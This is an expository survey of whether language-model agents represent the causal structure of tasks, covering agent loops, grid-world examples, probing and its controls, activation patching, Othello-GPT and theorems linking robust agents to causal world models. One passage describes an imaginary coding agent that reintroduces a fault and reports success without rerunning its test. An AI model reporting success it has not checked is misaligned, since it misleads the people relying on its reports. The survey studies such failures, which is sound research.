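# Whether language-model agents represent the causal structure of tasks

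## Language-model agents and the causal structure of a task

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly. At each call, the model reads what has happened so far and writes the next step, and ordinary code then executes that step. These agents write software, operate web pages and desktops, and control robots.

Every task given to a language-model agent has a causal structure. Some actions change some facts and leave others alone, some steps work only after others, and some moves are impossible or forbidden. An agent might succeed because it has a model of that structure or because a habit from its training happens to suit the test, and a single successful run can look the same in both cases.

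### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a harness, the code around the model that keeps it running without a person in between. On each turn, the harness gathers the context, the model reads it and chooses an action, and the harness executes the action, running any tools it needs, and appends the result to the context. In the version for robots that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, the task ends when the model replies without an action.

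The model can only write text, including tool calls. A tool call consists of a function's name and its arguments, such as "move" with the argument "RIGHT". The surrounding system runs the function and adds the result to the context (*OpaqueToolsBench*, 2026), and the model continues from there. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes this cycle as an observation oₜ leading to reasoning rₜ, then an action aₜ, then a new observation oₜ₊₁.

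*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early statement of this loop. It defines the context at step t as all observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent's policy as the probability of each action given that context, π(aₜ | cₜ). It also adds language to the set of actions. A piece of reasoning text, which the paper calls a "thought", changes the context and so can change the next action, but it doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation.

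A model that gives a single answer has no such contact with the world, so nothing outside the text can correct a false premise. Yao and colleagues compared this approach with a loop in which the model could search Wikipedia, using questions that need several facts, and labelled 50 failures of each by hand. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without search and none of those with it. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with search, against 16% without, and the errors with search included runs in which the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Actions can also do lasting damage, such as deleting a file that later steps need.

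The harness determines how much of the past the model sees. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) advises developers to remove the reasoning text of earlier turns from longer conversations. In their experiments for *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the model only the current situation, with no earlier observations or actions. The model can then use a conclusion from an earlier turn only if it can work it out again.

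### A task as a transition system

A task of this kind is a transition system with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the rule as a probability, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. In a deterministic environment, one next state has probability 1.

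The agent may be unable to see the full state. A coding agent, for instance, sees only the output of the commands it runs, not the whole computer. It then has to work from its history, and the most complete summary of that history is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Zhu gives the standard update, which applies the transition rule to the old belief and then reweights the result by how well each state accounts for the new observation.

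A grid with a key, a locked door and a goal shows all the parts of a task's causal structure. Okcu and colleagues use a 9 × 9 grid and describe its state with four entries: the agent's column x, its row y, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. The 39 walkable cells give 156 combinations, of which 142 are valid states. The following grid is smaller but works in much the same way.

```
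        x=1   x=2   x=3   x=4   x=5
y=1      .     A     D     .     G
y=2      K     .     #     .     .
```

The agent starts at A and can move LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. It picks up the key K by stepping onto that cell, and keeps it. The door D acts as a wall until the agent steps into it with the key, and then stays open. Walls are marked # and the goal is marked G. There are 36 combinations of the agent's position (nine walkable cells), whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, but the agent can reach only 16 of them. For example, it can never stand next to the goal with the door shut.

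Three transitions, with the state written as (x, y, has key, door open), contain most of what matters:

```
(2, 1, no,  no)  + RIGHT  →  (2, 1, no,  no)
(1, 1, no,  no)  + DOWN   →  (1, 2, yes, no)
(2, 1, yes, no)  + RIGHT  →  (3, 1, yes, yes)
```

In the first, the agent walks into the locked door and nothing changes. In the second, it steps onto the key. In the third, it takes the same action from the same position as in the first, but the outcome is different because it now holds the key.

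Having the key is therefore a precondition of opening the door, because the agent must have it before the action can have its effect. It is also a sub-goal, because every route from the start to the goal passes through a state in which the agent has the key. Standing at (1, 1) is neither, because the agent can reach the key through (2, 2) instead.

A constraint limits which actions or outcomes are possible or permitted. The wall at (3, 2) limits what is possible, and the environment enforces it. Suppose the instructions also forbid the agent to step on (1, 1), but the environment allows it. An agent that understood the transitions perfectly could cross that cell, reach the goal and still fail the task. Software work has both kinds of constraint. A program with a syntax error will not compile, but an agent can break the rule "do not edit the test files".

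The causal structure of the grid can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent's position and action have arrows to its next position. They also have arrows to "has key", because the agent gets the key by stepping onto the right cell. Position, action and "has key" all have arrows to "door open". "Has key" and "door open" also have arrows to the next position, because they determine whether a step into the doorway succeeds. Success depends only on position. The key therefore affects success only by way of the door, and the door does not affect the key.

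### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. The lowest level, association, concerns which facts go together in the data. In a hypothetical record of 100 games on the small grid, the player picked up the key in 80 games and reached the goal in 76 of those. In the other 20 games, the player never reached the goal. The probability of success given the key, P(success | key), is 95%, and without the key it is zero. A system that learns to predict such records will learn that picking up the key goes with success.

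Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Pearl writes the probability of success when someone makes the player take the key as P(success | do(key)). This probability can differ from 95%. For example, the players who fetched the key may have been the careful ones, and a careless player with the key might still wander until time ran out.

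An experimenter can also intervene on the environment. If an open cell replaces the door, the goal is three moves from the start, and fetching the key adds four moves for no benefit. This can be worked out from the transition rules without playing any new games, but not from the record of 100 games, because all of them had a door. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a variant without the door to test whether a useless key still attracts an agent.

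Some interventions change what an action does. In a grid from *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent walks along a corridor to a fork. The grid has two versions, and in one of them the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects. Nobody tells the agent which version it is in, so it has to find out from the results of its moves.

A counterfactual question is about one particular case that has already happened. Answering it means keeping the facts of that case, changing one thing and working out the rest. Suppose the door jams in one game out of five, and chance decides this before the game starts. A player fetches the key by way of (1, 1), finds the door jammed and loses. Had the player gone through (2, 2) instead, they would still have lost, because the door was jammed whichever way they went. A question about intervention is about games in general, where a player who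 takes the route through (2, 2) wins 80% of the time.

The three levels matter for language models because much of their training consists of predicting recorded text. Zhu points out that when the text is a transcript of observations and actions, next-token prediction includes predicting both which action tends to follow a given history and which observation tends to follow an action. Both are patterns in the record, and Zhu warns that producing plausible sequences does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions. Further training on interaction with an environment, where the model's own actions supply some of the missing interventions, can improve those predictions.

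### Inside the model

The language models in these agents are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's numbers separately. Each layer reads from the lists and adds its results back to them, so each list is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The harness or the model's own software picks one token and appends it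 to the text, and the process starts again. The numbers computed inside the network are its activations. Many researchers also call them representations, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably.

Both grid studies use gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI, it has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token. Counting the stream once after each layer gives 69,120 numbers per token. Arghal and colleagues write out their grids so that each cell is exactly one token. The network's design doesn't reserve a place for "has key" or "door open". If the model tracks the key, it does so through a pattern of activations that arose in training, which researchers have to search for.

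### Why equal scores can mislead

Two agents can solve the small grid in different ways. One has memorised seven moves (LEFT, DOWN, UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT), while the other works out its route from the transitions. Both reach the goal every time in the fewest possible moves, so no score on this grid can distinguish them. If the key is moved to (2, 2), the first agent misses it and ends up pushing against the locked door. If the door is removed instead, the first agent still makes the detour for the key.

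Yao and colleagues reported that *ReAct* beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and credited the combination of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributed the success to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. Even substituting synonyms in the examples affected performance. Models have improved greatly since then, but a high score on familiar tasks could still result from their similarity to examples the model has seen.

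*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each task three versions that share a goal and starting situation but differ in one rule, such as the letter case in which the agent must rewrite a notification. An agent that acts on a fixed habit can satisfy at most one version. On 37 computer tasks with the rules shown on video, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% under the three versions, but only 37.8% under all three. Some drop is unavoidable because three successes are harder to get than one, and the combined figure could not have exceeded the lowest single-version score of 48.6%. Still, testing only the third version would have given a score twice as high as the combined figure.

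*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that new layouts or characters can slow an agent's learning even when the underlying rules stay the same. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) scores agents' understanding of an environment separately from their success in it. It found that success mainly reflects how long and how tightly constrained the solution is.

Failures are just as ambiguous. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes an imaginary coding agent that repairs a faulty comparison, sees a different test failure, puts the original fault back in its next edit, and reports success without rerunning the test. A final score would record only a failed task, while the sequence of steps shows that the agent lost track of its earlier edit and skipped a check. The researchers predict that agents with equal scores will differ in these respects and so fail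 differently in real use, but they have not yet tested this.

The remedy for an agent's failure depends on the cause. An agent on the grid that pushes against the locked door ten times in a row may have the state wrong and register the key as already in hand, in which case a clearer observation should help. It may instead have the transition wrong, with nothing in the model connecting this key to this door, and a sentence of explanation might be enough. If it has both right and pushes anyway, more information is unlikely to help, because the fault lies in how the model gets from information to action. Okcu and colleagues start from the same concern that similar-looking failures can need different explanations and interventions.

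*ICLWorld* suggests that this is a practical problem for the strongest current agents. Liu and colleagues asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule just before it began to act. On the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of these questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and completed 19.6% of the runs. Picking the right rule from a list is much easier than carrying out a long workflow or guiding a robot arm, so clumsy execution may explain many of these failures. Whatever their cause, restating the rule would probably have prevented few of them.

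## What it means to represent a task, and how it is tested

An agent that fetches the key before it walks to the door seems to represent the fact that the door needs a key. This could mean three things, from weakest to strongest. The agent may act as if it had a model of the door, which it could do by following a memorised route. The fact may be decodable, meaning that a small classifier can read it from the language model's activations. A fact can be decodable even when nothing later in the network depends on it. Or the language model may use the fact to choose the agent's actions, in which case a wrong value inside the network would mislead the agent.

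### Three senses of "represent"

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call the ability to perform tasks across a range of relevant domains "instrumental knowledge". They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows how a system can answer correctly from patterns in wording. They say a system has "worldly knowledge" of a fact only if it uses a world model to grasp that fact. By a world model they mean a causal abstraction, a simplified version of a process that preserves its structure.

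Some researchers expect language models to have worldly knowledge to varying degrees, because detailed world models take a lot of resources and most tasks need only a coarse one. In a small grid task, for example, an agent doesn't need to represent the cells at (4, 2) and (5, 2), because the shortest route never enters them.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A network's activations at some layer represent a property, such as having the key, if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if they can in principle misrepresent the property in a particular case. Harding includes the third criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. To test for misrepresentation, one changes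 the activations to carry the property's true value, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the output improves. If an agent that was pushing against the locked door now turns back for the key, its activations had misrepresented the agent as having the key.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within one domain. An agent that always represented the key as two cells further away than it is might still fetch it every time. If correcting a representation makes no difference to the outcome, that is therefore only weak evidence that the representation was accurate.

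Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a formal definition. A world W, here the state of the grid, gives rise to an input X, the prompt, through an observation function α. The network's earlier layers f₁ turn X into activations Z, and its later layers f₂ turn Z into an output Y. The network contains a world model M, such as "has key: yes or no", if there are two simple functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, for which

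φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In other words, reading M from the activations gives the same answer as reading it from the world. Both functions must be simple, because otherwise a researcher could pick any g and define φ to match.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute M from the prompt, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if M determines some aspect of the output, such as whether the agent heads for the door. The equations only need to hold approximately, and a network that satisfies them loosely may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

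The definition covers only states, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore satisfy the definition and still hold no information about what any action does, so evidence that an agent tracks its state does not show that it knows how actions change that state.

### Applying the definitions to three agents

A lookup table can predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in calling such a table a model of the game. The memorised route on the small grid is also a lookup table, with one entry for each number of moves made so far. "Has key" can still be decoded from the agent's move counter, because it is false at 0 and 1 and true from 2 onwards. Changing the counter also changes the next move, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent uses a representation of whether it has the key.

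Moving the key to (2, 2) shows that the agent relies on the table. After two moves, the agent is at (1, 2) without the key, but its counter has a value that normally coincides with having it. Correcting the value to "no key" means setting the counter back to 0 or 1. This does not help, because the counter never represented whether the agent had the key. The agent then walks into the edge of the grid and, a few moves later, into the locked door.

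A different agent answers every question about the door correctly and still pushes against it without the key. Harding treats representation as relative to a task, so this model can use its information about the door to answer questions without using it to move. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general and so less explanatory. For agents, the distinction seems worth that loss, because a model's answers and moves can be inconsistent, as they were in *ICLWorld*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for "local" world models, which work only in some situations, and suspect that these are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

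Other agents receive the full state in the prompt, including a line such as "has key: yes". A probe for the key would then be almost perfectly accurate, but would show only that the network had not discarded that part of its input. The network has not learned a world model in the formal sense, though it may well use the information about the key. It is better to probe for something the prompt leaves out, such as whether a step into the doorway would succeed.

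The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number are enough to reconstruct the state of an n-dimensional system. An agent's record of past observations may therefore already contain the state in an accessible form, even if this isn't obvious, so researchers should run the same kind of probe on the input for comparison.

### Probes and their controls

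To train a probe for "has key", a researcher runs the agent many times and records the activations h at each step, along with a label y that is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if not. A logistic probe turns the activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a measure of error called the cross-entropy loss. The researcher then scores the probe on runs excluded from training. Whole runs must be excluded because neighbouring steps of one run are very similar.

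This probe is linear, since it depends on a single weighted sum. A two-layer probe computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results, so it can find more complicated patterns.

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about a property. If the agent has the key at half of all steps, an observer who knows nothing else is uncertain by one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new runs then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the key. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded at that layer, by that kind of function, in situations like those tested. A failed probe shows only that this kind of function did not find the property with the training data available.

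A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also built a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each distinct word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

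| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large two-layer probe is far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its real-task accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

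High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be detecting something else that usually accompanies the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity doesn't settle whether the representation encodes it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations usually identify the word, so they already contain some information about a label that depends only on the word.

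A probe meant to detect whether an agent has a key could easily learn to track time instead, because the agent usually lacks the key early in a run and has it later. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed, and copying earlier states succeeds more often. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, while another shuffles the real labels within each position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat the shuffled control, so position alone can't explain their performance. Their average lead over that control was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284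 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Conditional probing deals with known shortcuts directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the activations, and report

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance and 0 fills the place of the missing activations. For the key, B could contain the step number and the agent's position.

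Training a probe on the activations h alone and subtracting the baseline's score can mislead. Suppose the step number predicts the key correctly at 90% of steps, and the activations contain information only about the exceptions. A probe on the activations alone would do worse than the baseline, even though the activations supply the information the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case in the language model RoBERTa. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech declined in the later layers, but most of the decline was in information already available from the words themselves.

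A positive conditional result shows that the activations add usable information beyond the baseline B. A result near zero means that the probe found no additional information in them, even if its raw accuracy was high. Both results depend on the choice of B, because any shortcut left out of it remains a possible explanation.

Another control is to apply the same probe to a network with the same design but random weights. This network still passes on information about its input, so probes on it often do better than guessing. If the probe scores much higher on the trained network, training made the property easier to read. When the scores are similar, the probe is probably recovering something already accessible in the prompt. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, set a good standard by combining random labels, a call-order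 baseline and an untrained copy of the network.

### Changing the prompt and the activations

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that a model uses what the probe finds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models predicting sequences that depend on a hidden state, and found relevant information in earlier layers that the later computation did not use. To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change something and observe the output.

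The simplest change is to the prompt. In a counterfactual pair, two prompts place the agent at (2, 1) and differ only in whether it has the key. The best move is RIGHT with the key, and LEFT or DOWN without it. If the model switches its choice accordingly, the stated fact affects its action, but the cause may be either a general rule about doors or a learned association between those words and a move. If the choice stays the same, the fact made no difference in that case. The test needs a position where the key changes the best move, which rules out (4, 1), beyond the door, where RIGHT is best either way.

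Activation patching is used to find where in the model the fact affects the agent's choice. A researcher runs the prompt with the key and saves the activations at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the prompt without the key, replaces the activations at the same layer and token with the saved ones, and checks whether the agent now chooses RIGHT. The researcher repeats this across layers and tokens to map where the difference between the prompts affects the choice.

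A successful patch shows that the copied activations are enough to change the choice in that context. Those activations may contain much more than the key, so the two prompts should differ in as little else as possible. The model may still use the fact even if the patch fails, because other tokens can hold the same information and later layers can read it from them. A failed patch is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the fact when the researcher has patched many places at once.

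Steering adds a direction v to the model's activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction might be the weights of a probe or the average difference in activations between paired prompts. If adding a "has key" direction makes an agent without the key go to the door, this is evidence that the model uses something along that direction. A large α can also disrupt the model in general, so the experiment should also test random directions of the same length. When steering has no effect, as has happened with agents, the model may not use the direction, or α may have been too small, or the direction may have been added at the wrong layer.

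Harding sets a demanding standard for such experiments. An intervention that removes information about a property should make every plausible probe for that property less certain, while barely changing the results of probes for other properties. The model's output should also change in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs closer to 50% each. A switch to "was" would not count as the expected change, even if it made the answer worse, because "was" is also singular.

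The requirement that other properties stay the same is often hard to meet. On the small grid, the agent is more likely to have the key at later steps, so a change to one property may also change the other. Runs that break this pattern, such as games that start with the agent holding the key, make the two easier to separate.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how a model chooses its actions. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model in which, for example, position and "has key" determine the next move. The researcher then uses an alignment map to assign each variable to part of the network's activations, often a set of directions instead of particular neurons.

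An interchange intervention copies the value of one variable from one run into another. Suppose the agent is at (2, 1) without the key in one run and at (2, 2) with the key in the other. The researcher copies only the part of the activations assigned to "has key" from the run with the key into the run without it. According to the hypothesis, the network should then act as if it were at (2, 1) with the key and choose RIGHT. If it chooses UP, the best move at (2, 2), the intervention probably copied the position too. If it still chooses LEFT or DOWN, the intervention had no effect.

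Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the small model's. If it is close to 100% for every variable, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network on those inputs. A high score is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, because the hypothesis has to predict the results of many combinations. A low score is evidence against the hypothesis and the chosen map taken together, so the same hypothesis might score higher with a different map.

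That dependence on the map raises a serious objection. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. If each input produces a different set of activations, a sufficiently flexible map can label each set with whatever value the hypothesis needs. It can also send each swapped combination to activations that happen to produce the required output. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

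Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but the test would then miss any variable that a network stores in a non-linear form. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

One reply is to limit the map before the experiment begins. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do this by requiring g to come from a class of simple functions. Harding suggests using only linear probes, and among those the smallest that work, but treats both limits as provisional and the general question as unsolved. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that networks store information in the chosen form.

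Another safeguard is to repeat the test on an untrained network. If a map works equally well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned, so the experiment by Sutter and colleagues also supports using this control. Researchers can also test the map on new kinds of input, such as grids with different layouts. Harding regards generalisation as the mark of a correlation that holds for one consistent reason, and there is no reason to expect a codebook fitted to familiar grids to work on unfamiliar ones.

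Together, these replies justify restricted uses of the method. If the map is simple, fails on an untrained network and works on inputs unlike those used to fit it, high interchange accuracy supports the claim that a model uses a variable.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a language model comes from a network trained on Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour.

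Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games, which rules out simple memorisation of move lists.

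They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, little better than probes on an untrained network. Two-layer probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. As van Duijn and colleagues note, a sceptic could object that the probe, not the network, had computed the state of the board.

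To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They edited each layer from a middle one to the last, because later layers would otherwise have used the unedited board. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so the network was probably computing legal moves from the stored board.

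Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for black, white and empty. Converting "mine" into "black" requires reversing the answer on every other turn, which a two-layer probe can do but a single weighted sum cannot. The sceptic was therefore partly right, since the original probe computed part of the answer itself, although only through a simple conversion. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a linear representation, because the probe may have been trained on the wrong labels.

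Steering also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's colour with an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues also found a "flipped" direction, which marks the discs that the latest move turned over. This direction represents a little more than the state, because it includes what an action changed.

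*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This account is incomplete, because from about the middle of the game Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler rules.

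In 2024, researchers trying to reverse-engineer the network found evidence that it computes even the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. The researchers could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact procedure. Such a network can still have a world model under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, because that definition concerns what the activations contain, not how they were computed. Separate rules may also be a reasonable solution for a network with eight layers, which cannot replay 60 moves one by one. However, they are likely to fail in situations that were rare in training, where a compact procedure would still work.

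Later studies disagree about how much the case proves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' accuracy with a floor, which is the accuracy obtainable from a board where discs never change colour. Only accuracy above that floor counts as evidence that the model tracks the flips. The evidence for a world model is strongest when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a mapping between their internal features without using matched examples. They report up to 99% accuracy and very similar board features across the models, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. The result suggests that models with different designs learn the same structure, but it doesn't test whether they use it. With the largest set of generated games, every model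 made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, whereas it would have been less than 0.2% if each move had kept the single-move error rate.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a more negative result. It trained Othello models further on small sets of new examples and tested whether they generalised according to the board. A model that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. The models had played legally almost 100% of the time, but they did not use the board as a basis for the new tasks. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which concern only the choice of the next move, because a network can use its representation of the board for that choice without using it for other tasks.

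Yildirim and Paul doubt that the Othello-GPT result extends easily to models trained on ordinary language. Othello-GPT was trained on an enormous number of games from a very small domain, and each square had its own token. A web page or a software project has no fixed list of parts, and text seldom records every step that led to its current state.

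## Does competent action require a causal model?

In the Othello-GPT experiments, researchers looked for a model inside one network. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind apply to any agent, whatever its design or training. They show that if the agent performs well across enough situations, its behaviour must contain a model of its environment.

Earlier arguments for this conclusion were weak. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often quote as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller has a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that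 the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to what it senses.

### Regret in a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent may see only some of these variables. A utility function U scores the outcome, and the agent's regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

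δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

The environment then changes, and Richens and Everitt treat this change, called a distributional shift, as an intervention on the variables. A "local" intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which chance decides which of two interventions takes place. The agent learns which shift has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment.

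The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects utility. This holds for forecasting and classification but not for most control tasks. It further assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, because otherwise one fixed policy would be optimal under every shift.

Suppose an agent's policies are optimal under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much utility varies but never its average. They also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy under any such mixture of interventions.

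### How choices reveal causes

The proof relies on finding when the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an agent chooses between boots and shoes without looking outside. Boots score 3 points more than shoes on a wet path and 1 point less on a dry one. The path is wet 80% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. An experimenter knows these score differences but doesn't know the probabilities or whether rain affects the path at all.

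The experimenter first prevents rain. Boots now gain 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.6 points on average, so the agent picks shoes. That choice reveals only that the figure is negative. To find its size, the experimenter mixes this intervention with one whose effect is already known, hosing the path, which makes boots worth 3 points. With probability q the experimenter prevents rain, and otherwise hoses the path. The agent knows q but not which of the two has happened, and boots gain

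−0.6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3.6q.

As q rises from 0, the agent switches from boots to shoes at q = 0.833. From this switch, the experimenter can calculate p, the probability of a wet path without rain. If g is the gain from boots without rain, then 0.833g + 3 × 0.167 = 0, so g = −0.6. Since g = 3p − (1 − p), p is 0.1.

Next, the experimenter mixes making it rain with drying the path, which makes boots worth −1. The agent switches at q = 0.3125, which gives a probability of 0.8. This differs from the earlier estimate, so rain affects the path. If the path had affected the rain but not the reverse, forcing it to rain would have left the path unchanged, and the two estimates would have been equal.

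A record of rainy days and wet paths cannot show whether rain causes wet paths or wet paths cause rain, because the same statistics fit either direction. Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent can achieve low regret under all the distribution shifts they consider only if its training data, together with any assumptions it makes, are enough to identify the causal graph.

In larger graphs, the proof fixes every variable except one, so that the remaining variable depends only on its direct causes. It starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes.

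An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds 0.3 points, it can switch only where the wrong choice loses at most 0.3 points, which in the first experiment means between q = 0.75 and q = 0.917. The experimenter's estimate of the 10% probability could then be anything from 0% to 18%. Such an estimate is still accurate enough to show that rain wets the path, but not to detect an influence that raised the probability from 10% to 15%.

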